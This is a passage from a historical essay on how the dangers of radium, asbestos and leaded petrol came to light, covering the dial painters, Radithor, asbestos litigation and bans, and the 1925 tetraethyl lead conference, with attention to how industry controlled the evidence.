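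Some of that opinion came from the sellers. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the largest American producer, ran a laboratory and a journal called *Radium* in which physicians reported their results. *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994), a history of American research on radium poisoning, describes how the laboratory's director, Frederick Proescher, injected 34 people with radium. In 1913 and 1914, Proescher reported that patients tolerated up to 1,000 microcuries (the radioactivity of one milligram of radium) well, and he estimated the lethal dose at 60,000. With eighty more years of evidence, Rowland estimates that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries has a 30 to 50% chance of developing cancer of the bone or head.

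Proescher could not have seen this in 1914, because the earliest known bone cancer from radium appeared five years after exposure. The promoters also seem to have been sincere. One member of the company's staff swallowed radium as an experiment and lived to 69. Everett Field, a New York doctor who claimed to have given 6,000 injections in twelve years, died at 81 with radium in his own bones. Doctors like these could point to their own good health as evidence that radium was safe, but that evidence was very misleading.

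### How radium damages bone

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, so the body builds it into bone. There it keeps decaying and emitting alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue but do concentrated damage along the way. Skin stops alpha particles that come from outside the body, but those emitted inside bone hit the cells that make new bone. *Comparative Aspects of Osteosarcoma Pathogenesis in Humans and Dogs* describes DNA damage in those cells as the first step towards bone sarcoma, a type of cancer. Radium also decays into radon gas, which collects in the sinuses and in the air spaces behind the ear and can cause cancer there.

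The best evidence on how long radium stays in the body comes from a state hospital in Elgin, Illinois, where doctors injected 32 patients, most of them with schizophrenia, around 1930. The hospital recorded each dose. More than twenty years later, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory measured the radium that remained in 19 of these patients. They found that the fraction R left after t days was roughly:

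R = 0.54 × t^−0.52

| Time since injection | Share of the radium still in the body |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 54% |
| 1 month | 9% |
| 1 year | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 0.8% |
| 30 years | 0.4% |

The body gets rid of most of the radium within a month but loses the rest slowly. Between the first year and the thirtieth, the amount falls only about sixfold. Radioactive decay removes little of it, because the common form, radium-226, has a half-life of 1,600 years. Researchers later found that people with small doses shed radium faster than predicted, but in people with large doses, the remaining radium irradiated the skeleton for life.

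### The dial painters

Radium mixed with zinc sulphide makes a paint that glows in the dark. During the First World War, soldiers and pilots needed instruments they could read at night, and afterwards the public bought luminous watches by the million. The two largest painting workshops belonged to the U.S. Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, and the Radium Dial Company in Ottawa, Illinois. Most of the painters were young women, many of them teenagers, and they pointed their brushes with their lips.

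*Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) describes dial painting as a glamorous and patriotic job at a time when many people thought radium was good for them. According to the State of New Jersey's account of the plant in Orange, supervisors told the painters that the paint was perfectly safe, although the company gave its chemists protection. One painter remembered that in 1918 Sabin von Sochocky, the paint's inventor, walked past and told her not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her sick. The next year the company handed out cloths for shaping the brushes, then took them away because they wasted paint. In a 1928 interview reprinted in *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025), a painter said the same had happened to the water for rinsing brushes. Another painter's husband recalled,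 forty years after her death, that the inside of her mouth had glowed.

Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, estimated that a painter could swallow 500 milligrams of paint a day. Estimates of the paint's strength vary, so this might have contained anything from 2.5 to 17 microcuries of radium. About a fifth of what a person swallows reaches the blood. The smallest amount in the blood that researchers later linked to a bone cancer was 100 microcuries:

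100 ÷ (2.5 × 0.2) = 200 working days

100 ÷ (17 × 0.2) ≈ 30 working days

A painter could therefore take in a dangerous quantity in less than a year, and perhaps in six weeks, while feeling perfectly well.

Specialists already feared radium's rays, but they overlooked the danger of swallowing it. The U.S. Bureau of Standards measured nearly all the radium sold in the country, and Coursey describes a section chief there with burned hands who warned new staff about radium. Government doctors studied the section's staff for 18 months from 1922 because they expected radiation to harm the blood. They were thinking of rays from sealed sources outside the body, and although they suspected damage to bone marrow, they did not connect it with swallowing radium. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the Orange company, had drunk some to see how fast it left his body.

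In January 1923 a chemist working for New Jersey's labour department wrote that he suspected radium was making the painters ill. The following year Theodor Blum, a dentist, published a case of what he called "radium jaw", in which the jawbone became infected and died. By 1925 the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman had reported five dead women and twelve living ones with similar symptoms. Harrison Martland, a pathologist who became the county's medical examiner, then supplied the strongest evidence by detecting gamma rays coming from living painters and radon in their breath. This showed that the women themselves were radioactive, whereas the company could still dispute what had caused a bad jaw or anaemia.

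### The company's investigation of itself

U.S. Radium had learned the likely cause before Martland published. In 1924 it hired Cecil and Katherine Drinker and William Castle of Harvard to examine the plant, and on 3 June Cecil Drinker reported that radium looked suspicious. The company asked the investigators not to publish, citing lawsuits. It also sent New Jersey's labour department an altered version of the report, according to an article by the Harvard School of Public Health. Alice Hamilton, a colleague of the Drinkers, heard about the alteration through the National Consumers League and wrote to Katherine Drinker that the state's copy showed "every girl is in perfect condition". The Drinkers then published the real report in 1925 despite the threat of a lawsuit.

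The company also turned to Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that dial painting posed no industrial hazard, although he knew of five Orange painters who had died of causes nobody could determine. A year later he examined a painter from another company, in Connecticut, who had broken her thigh bone when she tripped, without falling. Her body contained about 100 microcuries of radium. By 1928 Flinn had accepted that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble". His reversal suggests that he had been wrong rather than dishonest, but his first conclusion had helped the company for two years.

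Five of the painters sued. New Jersey allowed two years for such claims, and most of the women had left the plant before they knew what was wrong with them. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for the company, testified about the radium she had measured in their bodies. The company settled in June 1928, agreeing to pay each woman $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical bills. Two weeks later its president wrote to New York City's health commissioner that the company had had "a perfect defense", partly because of the time limit. He did not mention Martland, but said that the firm had employed "cripples" out of kindness and that the public now blamed radium for whatever those workers suffered from. In Illinois the painter Catherine Donohue won her case against Radium Dial in 1938 and died a few months later, aged 35.

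Painters mostly stopped pointing brushes with their lips between 1925 and 1927. Newspaper coverage of the deaths made recruiting so hard that U.S. Radium closed its Orange workshop by 1926. The industry grew again during the Second World War, but according to Rowland, nobody who started dial work after 1925 has developed a cancer attributable to radium. In Europe, where painters commonly applied the paint with glass rods or metal pens, workers seem to have escaped these injuries from the beginning. The precaution would have cost almost nothing, so it would have been worth taking in 1918 even if von Sochocky had thought he had only a small chance of being right.

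### How many people radium harmed

Scientists eventually gathered records of 6,675 people with known or probable exposure to radium, including painters, patients and chemists. Of these, 85 developed bone sarcomas and 37 developed cancers of the sinuses or the air spaces behind the ear. Five had both, so 117 people had a cancer known to come from radium.

The dose made an enormous difference. Scientists measured the radium in 2,383 of these people and ranked them by how much had entered their blood, counting each microcurie of radium-228, a cheaper form that the Orange company used from 1919, as 2.5 because it causes more bone cancer. None of the 2,101 people with the lowest intakes had a bone sarcoma. Among the remaining 282, there were 64:

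64 ÷ 282 ≈ 23%

The true risk at high doses was probably somewhat lower than this, because researchers found some people through their symptoms, but the contrast is too large for that bias to explain.

Bone sarcomas appeared between 5 and 63 years after first exposure, and head cancers after at least 19 years. One woman began painting with radium in Ottawa in 1923, when she was 15, and left four years later. Doctors treated her in 1973 for a cancer of the middle ear and the bone behind it, and she died in 1976. Scientists calculated from a 1974 measurement that about 274 microcuries of radium had originally entered her blood. Decades later, Martinez and colleagues found a note in her file cautioning that facial paralysis may have made the breath test read too low.

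Rowland, who had directed the Argonne research centre, thought people had overlooked how many of the exposed stayed healthy. Among 1,235 women who had entered the industry before 1930, 529 had died by the end of 1976, when ordinary death rates predicted 461. Without the bone and head cancers, 455 had died and 460 deaths were expected. But the study left out the most heavily exposed early painters, who had died of anaemia or infection before researchers began to follow the group. In one group of 1,261 painters, 26 died of breast cancer when researchers expected 16, and nobody has shown whether radium was the cause. Loutit (1970), in *Malignancy from Radium*, argued from Martland's early cases that large doses had also caused cancers of the bone marrow, though later studies found no clear excess of leukaemia. Martinez and colleagues are now tracing deaths among 3,276 dial workers through 2019,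 by which time nearly all had died.

Whether early users misjudged the danger of radium therefore depended on how they used it. Someone who wore a luminous watch and thought it harmless was about right, but painters who believed what their supervisors told them feared radium far too little.

### Radithor

Radithor was distilled water with radium in it. William Bailey's company in New Jersey sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930 at a dollar each, and recommended one a day. Each bottle supposedly contained 2 microcuries of radium, of which about 0.4 would reach the blood. A customer who followed the recommendation would have absorbed 100 microcuries in 250 days, or sooner, because some of the radium was radium-228.

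Eben Byers, a wealthy Pittsburgh businessman and former amateur golf champion, injured his arm in 1927 and started drinking Radithor on a doctor's recommendation. By one estimate he drank 1,400 bottles. He lost much of his jaw, developed an abscess in his brain and died on 31 March 1932. When scientists exhumed his body in 1965, they calculated that about 950 microcuries had reached his blood. At the strength on the label, 1,400 bottles would have accounted for only 560 of those, so either he drank more than estimated or the bottles were stronger than labelled. *Time* gave his death a full page, and Radithor soon disappeared. Bailey had drunk it too, and died of bladder cancer at 64.

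American regulators had few powers over a product like Radithor. The drug law of 1906 prohibited false labels, but Radithor did contain radium. Officials had more success against products that contained less radium than their makers promised, which were less likely to hurt anyone. There were many such products, since radium cost more than $50,000 a gram for most of the 1920s and sellers had good reason to leave it out. Some jars and tonics supplied only radon, which loses half its activity in less than four days. "Radium" was also a brand name for butter and condoms that contained none.

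The Federal Trade Commission could act against misleading advertisements. It took evidence from Byers at his home when he was too ill to travel, and in December 1931 it ordered Bailey to stop claiming that Radithor was healthy or harmless. The Food and Drug Administration put Radithor in a travelling exhibition of dangerous products that it could not ban. Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them until 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people.

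Doctors kept using radium as a treatment after Byers's death. *Comparing absorbed doses and radiation risk of the α-emitting bone-seekers* describes 899 mostly young patients who received repeated injections of radium-224, a short-lived form, mainly between 1945 and 1955. Doctors hoped it would treat tuberculosis, which people feared enough that a risky remedy looked attractive.

### Why asbestos diseases take decades

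Unlike radium tonics, asbestos was useful. It does not burn, it insulates well, and manufacturers can weave it into cloth or mix it with cement. In 1903 a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed about 600 people after the safety curtain jammed, and cities began to insist on better fire protection. Asbestos went into theatre curtains, ships' boiler rooms, schools and car brakes. It must have saved some people from fire in every decade, though nobody has counted them. Its reputation for safety spread to uses where fire hardly mattered. From 1952 to 1956 the cigarette company Lorillard sold its Kent brand with a filter containing blue asbestos and advertised the filter as protecting smokers' health.

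Asbestos fibres are dangerous because they are thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung and too long for the body to remove. White blood cells normally swallow dust particles and carry them away. When a fibre is longer than the cell, the cell wraps around part of it, leaks corrosive chemicals into the surrounding tissue and dies. More cells arrive and do the same. The lung repairs the damage with scar tissue, which gradually makes it too stiff to take in enough oxygen. Doctors call this scarring asbestosis. It usually follows years of heavy exposure and can get worse after the person leaves the job, because the fibres remain in the lung.

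Some fibres work their way to the lining of the lungs, where the same irritation, together with direct damage to chromosomes, can cause mesothelioma. Much smaller exposures can be enough. A cell generally becomes cancerous only after it has lost several of the genes that restrain its growth, and each loss is a rare accident. If a cancer needs k such accidents, and each has a small chance u of happening in any year, the chance that all of them have happened after t years is roughly:

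(u × t)^k

The chance of the cancer appearing in a given year then rises in proportion to t^(k−1). Among asbestos workers, the yearly death rate from mesothelioma does rise with roughly the third or fourth power of the time since they first breathed the dust, so doubling that time multiplies the yearly risk by between 8 and 16. With the third power, a worker's yearly risk ten years after starting is only 1/64 of the risk after forty. A doctor who carefully examined a workforce after ten years might find no mesothelioma.

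### Four warnings about asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos among the dusty trades that were plainly injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. Deane had no death rates, only her observations in the factories and the microscope examination. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room of an asbestos factory. Murray described the case to a government committee in 1906, but added that he understood factories were now doing more to control dust. The committee did not make the disease eligible for compensation.

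Hoffman, the statistician who later investigated the dial painters, reported in 1918 that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had money at stake and acted on much thinner evidence than governments wanted.

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, provided the first large survey in 1930. They examined 363 British asbestos textile workers and found scarred lungs in 95 of them:

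| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With scarred lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 (26%) |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 (32%) |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 (81%) |

Nearly two thirds of these workers had been in the industry for less than ten years, so the workforce looked healthier than it would later become. Merewether and Price also examined only people who were still working, which excluded anyone who had died or become too ill to work. The real risk was therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

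Britain responded in 1931 with dust regulations for factories that made asbestos products, but these left out most of the people who used the products, such as the men who insulated boilers and ships. American asbestos consumption rose from about 20,000 tons in 1900 to about 190,000 in 1930 and 660,000 in 1950.

The epidemiologist Richard Doll published the third warning in 1955. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in dusty parts of a factory in Rochdale, in northern England. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from ordinary death rates. The probability of so many deaths by chance is about one in a billion. The group was small, and because all the men had started work before the 1931 regulations, manufacturers could argue that Doll had measured a danger they had already dealt with. He also thought the risk was falling.

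A 1964 study by Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, and his colleagues made that argument much harder to sustain. They studied men who installed insulation on building sites, where exposure was lighter and less regular than in a factory. They used a trade union's membership records to identify 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943, and traced them through 1962. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45, compared with an expected 6.6. Four men had died of mesothelioma, a disease so rare that most doctors never saw a case. In 1960, doctors in South Africa had reported 33 cases of mesothelioma from a region that mined blue asbestos, and some of the patients had lived near the mines but never worked in them.

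Asbestos first sickened factory workers and miners, then the much larger number of people who installed it and families who breathed the dust from work clothes. Smoking obscured the pattern because the families of smokers who died naturally blamed cigarettes. Insulation workers who didn't smoke died of lung cancer about five times as often as other non-smokers, while those who smoked did so about fifty times as often. Asbestos also had no equivalent of Martland's breath test, which could measure the radium in a living patient's body.

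### What manufacturers knew and workers believed

By the 1930s, asbestos manufacturers knew more about the dangers of their product than their customers did. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year a group of companies paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State on condition that they could control publication. The laboratory's director noticed a high rate of tumours in mice that had breathed the dust. He considered the experiment badly controlled and wanted to repeat it, but died in 1946. The companies had references to cancer removed before the results appeared in 1951.

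A Johns-Manville doctor reported in 1949 that several workers had signs of asbestosis on their X-rays but no symptoms. He advised against telling them, so that they could keep working in peace. The Rochdale factory's owners tried to stop Doll from publishing.

Concealment cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone could buy Merewether and Price's report in 1930. But few insulation workers read British government papers, and they relied instead on talk on the job. Clarence Borel, who worked with asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, later sued the manufacturers. He testified that he and other insulators knew the dust was bad and used to discuss whether it could give them tuberculosis. They reassured one another that "it dissolves as it hits your lungs". Borel died of mesothelioma before the trial. His testimony is unusually good evidence of what an exposed person thought, because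 it records both his worry about the dust and the mistaken belief that eased it.

Borel's victory in 1973 began the modern era of asbestos lawsuits, as *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts. American asbestos consumption peaked the same year. Lawyers then obtained Simpson's letters and other company papers, and juries who read them awarded damages large enough to push Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982. In Britain that year, a television documentary told the story of Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma after working in an asbestos factory for a few months as a teenager. The documentary alarmed the public and led to tighter rules, more than eighty years after Deane's warning.

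### The deaths and the bans

The World Health Organization estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year. This figure comes from models, since many countries do not record mesothelioma properly and death certificates cannot show which lung cancers asbestos caused. In Britain, which imported a great deal of asbestos, the government estimates about 5,000 deaths a year, roughly three times the number of road deaths. Radium poisoning is at least as famous but killed far fewer people. Even if radium caused ten times as many cancers as the 117 in Rowland's files, asbestos kills that many people in less than three days at the WHO's estimated rate.

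More than 50 countries have banned asbestos. Britain banned the blue and brown types in 1985 and the white type, chrysotile, in 1999. Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine chrysotile, and builders in much of Asia still use it in cement roofing.

The United States took longer than most rich countries to ban asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. The main use was in chlorine production, and the agency gave some plants up to twelve years to change their equipment.

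In June 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the ban, and the court put the legal challenges on hold (National Law Review, *EPA’s 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused as Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance*, 2025). Three weeks after the announcement, the agency decided to keep the ban after all (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). When the case resumed, chemical companies argued that the rule went too far, while health groups and unions argued that it did not go far enough (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

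On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges because, as Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, none of the challengers had shown that they had the legal right to sue. The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful, and Engelhardt noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar rule. The ban also does not cover the asbestos already in American buildings, and someone who inhales asbestos dust during a renovation this year may not fall ill until the 2060s.

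## Leaded petrol: how company and government files show an alarm being settled

Radium and asbestos came into wide use before most of their users had heard a serious warning, but leaded petrol became a newspaper scandal within two years of going on sale. New York City banned it, and its makers took it off the market. Ten years later most American motorists were buying it, apparently without much worry. Company letters, government bulletins and a conference transcript show how that happened.

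### Engine knock and its cures

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder, then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work from each gallon, but past a certain point part of the mixture explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly outward from the spark. The driver hears a metallic rattle called knock, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, wanted higher compression because it promised more power and because many Americans expected their oil to run short.

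At a government conference in 1925, Kettering described his search for a cure for engine knock. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the conference word for word. Iodine worked at 3% of the fuel and aniline at about 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. In 1921 his colleague Thomas Midgley tried tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid that dissolves in petrol, and one part in 1,300 was enough. As it burns, it releases fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chain reactions that cause knock. The oxide also fouled the spark plugs, so the chemists added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

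Midgley knew of alternatives to lead. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how he drove to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised its clean burning. (Herbert Needleman's own research helped to end leaded petrol, so he is not a neutral historian.) But Midgley expected alcohol from farm waste to cost $2 a gallon, or 60 cents for the alcohol in each gallon of the blend. Benzol, a liquid made from coal, also prevented knock, and blends containing it made up 70% of the motor fuel used in Baltimore in 1923. Like lead, benzol was poisonous, and doctors now know that it causes leukaemia. By April 1925 Kettering and Midgley were telling the public that no other material would work.

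Everyone involved knew that lead was a poison. It had crippled painters and potters for centuries, and several European countries had restricted lead paint indoors since 1909. In 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a government chemist, warned that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the company about it. Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, although he admitted he had no experimental data.

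General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name. Kovarik explains in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the chemical company du Pont, which made most of the tetraethyl lead, owned a third of General Motors.

### Five deaths at Bayway

Leaded petrol first went on sale on 1 February 1923, at a filling station in Dayton, Ohio. At first it endangered mainly the people who made and mixed the concentrated additive, which passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. By the summer of 1924 the additive had killed workers in Dayton and at du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, but the deaths had received little publicity.

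In late October 1924 Ernest Oelgert, who worked at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, began to hallucinate and ran around shouting that people were coming at him. He died in hospital. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Workers at the Deepwater plant already called it "the house of butterflies" because they hallucinated insects.

Bayway was close enough to New York for reporters to visit. Newspapers printed headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim" above pictures of workers in straitjackets, and the additive became known as "looney gas". New York City, New Jersey and Philadelphia banned leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee add New York State to the list, but its health commissioner told the 1925 conference that the state had banned only the concentrated fluid. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, complained in a February 1925 letter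 that by doing so the state's health council had virtually authorised sales to the public (Henderson, 1925).

The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published the results of animal experiments with exhaust fumes, and the *New York Times* reported "No peril to public". General Motors had paid for the experiments under an agreement that let the Ethyl company criticise and approve drafts before publication. The bureau's staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters. Public health scientists, including Cecil Drinker, who had investigated the dial painters, objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

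No polls measured how frightened motorists were. Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist whom General Motors had hired after the Dayton deaths, said that newspapers had convinced men all over the country that leaded petrol had poisoned them. He had examined one who turned out to have a gum infection.

Commander Wilson, a naval officer, found that his men disliked two experimental aircraft fuels that smelled bad but didn't mind spilling leaded petrol on themselves, and he had trouble making them wash it off. Despite all the publicity, none had objected to using it. Henderson noted that chlorine and hydrogen sulphide seldom kill workers because the irritation or the stench drives people away. Tetraethyl lead gives no such warning. The public's fear therefore depended on newspaper coverage, and little else would sustain it once the coverage faded.

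### One day in Washington

The Ethyl company suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Fifteen days later, about a hundred officials, scientists, company men and trade unionists met in Washington at the invitation of Surgeon General Cumming. He began by telling them that no federal law allowed him to stop the sale of leaded petrol, even if they decided it was harmful.

The companies argued that they had learned to make the additive safely. Du Pont's manager said one of its plants had produced 1.75 million pounds since July 1924 without a serious mishap, although workers had been killed when its newer plant started up. Kehoe reported that 18 of about 100 men at the Dayton mixing plant had shown some symptoms since August. The industry saw this as an improvement, but David Edsall, dean of Harvard's public health school, called it a high rate for any lead trade.

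The companies also had evidence that the public was unharmed. Detroit's health commissioner had interviewed 170 men who handled leaded petrol, most of whom had spilled it on themselves. Only one blamed it for an illness, and when questioned further he reported no ill effects. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio had written to health officers in 13 cities. The 11 who replied knew of no injuries, and he thought more than two years of sales would have revealed any. Hayhurst did not mention that the Ethyl company was paying him as a consultant. A week earlier he had written privately that he could quite agree with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

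Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, accepted that a company could control conditions in a factory, but asked how anyone would control the whole country. She knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even with good doctors and conscientious employers. She also refused to believe that lead was the only cure for knock. During the war, a varnish solvent had poisoned about 92 British aircraft workers and killed 12. Chemists there found a substitute in 1917, when Britain was desperate for planes.

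Henderson estimated the dose from the level of carbon monoxide in New York's streets and the amount of lead an exhaust would emit with each litre of that gas. He calculated that if all cars used leaded petrol, a man who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead. One milligram a day was thought almost certain to cause poisoning. He added that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case.

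Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist in lead, was more worried about the total. The additive put about 3.2 grams of lead into each gallon, and Kettering had said that Americans would soon burn 15 billion gallons a year:

15 billion × 3.2 grams = 48,000 tonnes

Aub estimated the amount of lead at 50,000 tons. He was not certain that this much would poison people, but thought someone should first prove that it would not. According to Needleman and Gee, American cars released about 200,000 tonnes a year when emissions peaked in the mid-1970s.

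Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl company, answered that tetraethyl lead was an "apparent gift of God" that would save enormous quantities of oil. He asked whether the companies should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a trade union body, replied that it was not a gift of God for the men it had killed.

New York's health commissioner proposed that a committee of experts study the question and that sales stop until it reported. Howard said that the company would probably agree with the policy but objected "most strenuously" to the conference demanding it. The delegates gave way and instead praised the company's "wise" decision to suspend sales temporarily, which left it free to resume them whenever it chose. They also resolved that public money should pay for the study.

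### The study of 252 men

The committee had seven members, including Edsall. It had about seven months, which was too short to start an experiment and wait for the results, so its doctors examined men in Dayton and Cincinnati who had already worked with leaded petrol, typically for about two years. They compared these men with others who did similar jobs using ordinary petrol, and with factory workers who breathed lead dust.

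The methods were good for the time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that he even removed badges and buttons that might reveal the man's employer. The other doctors and the laboratory staff therefore did not know who had handled leaded petrol. They looked for symptoms, lead in the faeces, and "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks can be an early sign that the body is absorbing lead.

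The report of the Surgeon General's committee (1926) gives these results for lead in the faeces:

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

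Drivers who used leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it had probably absorbed more than their comparison group, although the 6% in that group was one man. Blood tests showed the same pattern. The doctors found no definite case of lead poisoning among the drivers or garage workers. On 17 January 1926, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that the states regulated it.

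A study like this could detect a substance that was quickly making a large share of its users ill, and it did detect lead absorption in the dusty factories. But the two groups that used leaded petrol included only 134 men. If 2.2% of such men developed lead poisoning within two years, a study of 134 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. Burnham had counted roughly 760,000 American drivers, garage hands and filling station workers, and 2.2% of them is about 17,000 people.

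The study was even less able to detect slow harm to the whole population:

- Everyone in it was a man fit enough to be at work. It included no children, whose brains are more vulnerable, and nobody who had left his job because he was ill.
- Leaded petrol never exceeded 5% of the petrol sold in Dayton or Cincinnati. By the mid-1930s it made up at least 70% of American sales, so city air would contain far more lead than these men had breathed.
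- The doctors looked for the recognised signs of poisoning and did not test intelligence. If they had tested the two groups of drivers, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to six IQ points, which is more than most later estimates of the average loss in children.

Even a man with symptoms was hard to classify. One night worker in Dayton filled 50 to 70 tanks with leaded petrol between 1.30 and 4.30 each morning. He had been drowsy for four months, his arm muscles had twitched for about a year, and he had pins and needles in his arms and back. Lead might have caused these symptoms, but the garage also contained enough carbon monoxide to make a visiting investigator ill. The committee's summary mentions him only because a hose had splashed petrol into his eyes.

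### What could anyone fairly conclude in 1926?

The committee understood most of these weaknesses. Its report warned that the group was small and the exposure short, that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to pay for more. Two days later a second conference, which Hamilton and Burnham attended, adopted the report unanimously.

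It was fair to conclude that leaded petrol was not causing recognisable poisoning among drivers after two years. Some of the warnings had been too strong. In the 1970s, when nearly all American petrol was leaded, city air typically held one to a few micrograms of lead per cubic metre. A man spending ten hours in the street would have inhaled about a hundredth of a milligram, perhaps a fiftieth of what Henderson had predicted, though exposure would have been higher on Fifth Avenue at its busiest. The public would have been wrong to expect ordinary pedestrians to collapse like the men at Bayway.

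The committee decided whether there was enough evidence for a ban. It did not say that leaded petrol was safe, and that would not have been a fair conclusion. Nor did it weigh the drawbacks of waiting a few more years against the harm if Aub's suspicion was right. According to Needleman and Gee, committee member Charles-Edward Winslow wanted to recommend a continued search for alternatives, but the final report left this out.

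Leaded petrol went back on sale, but the caveats stayed in a government bulletin. In September 1926 the communist *Daily Worker* described big signs at Standard Oil stations announcing that Ethyl was back. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926) mocked the motorists' relief: "They had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty." This is satire from a hostile newspaper, but it shows how motorists could take a report full of doubts as an all-clear.

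Henderson had predicted something like this in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech in which he said that poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

### Kehoe's rule and the money for research

At the 1925 conference Kehoe promised on the industry's behalf that distribution of leaded petrol would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard so useful a material on the basis of opinions. Historians call this requirement that critics demonstrate harm before anyone acts "Kehoe's rule".

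Several of the scientists wanted the opposite rule, that the companies must prove safety first. But no experiment can prove that a substance never hurts anyone, and a Pennsylvania health official pointed out that the same reasoning would abolish lead storage batteries. Kehoe's rule is too demanding in the other direction, because it always requires something close to certainty about a danger before taking precautions. Even a fairly unlikely danger can justify a precaution if it could harm a whole population.

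The rule also depends on somebody looking for the harm. Congress never funded the research the committee had asked for, and the Public Health Service never did it. Instead, the Ethyl company, General Motors and du Pont gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Its director, Kehoe, was also the Ethyl company's medical director. Needleman and Gee report that for about forty years the industry paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead.

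This is a clear case of control of the evidence, in which those who profit from a technology also produce, fund or withhold the data on its harms. That control began before Bayway. Henderson told the conference that in 1922 the company had asked him and other physiologists whether they would investigate the additive. They agreed, provided they could work freely, and the company dropped the idea.

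Asbestos manufacturers had inconvenient results removed from a report, but an industry can also control the evidence without falsehood. Kehoe's most influential measurements were correct. In 1925 he tested men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found lead in their bodies. Edsall and Aub wrongly told him that he must have made a mistake, because normal people excreted no lead. The committee's chemists later found small amounts of lead in ten government laboratory workers with no known exposure.

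Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. He concluded that lead was a natural part of human life, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, and that nobody was harmed below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. But the villagers' utensils contained lead, and Mexican potters commonly used lead glazes. To tell whether lead was natural or only widespread, a researcher needed people, or at least materials, that industry and metalworking had never contaminated, and Kehoe's laboratory had no incentive to look for them.

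Official bodies repeated the industry's conclusions. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticising Ethyl petrol and called the fuel "entirely safe" to the health of the public. In 1959 the Public Health Service let the company put a third more lead into each gallon, though the Service's advisers regretted that nobody had carried out the research recommended in 1926. A motorist who trusted the government in those years would have seen no reason to worry.

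### Patterson's measurements and Needleman's teeth

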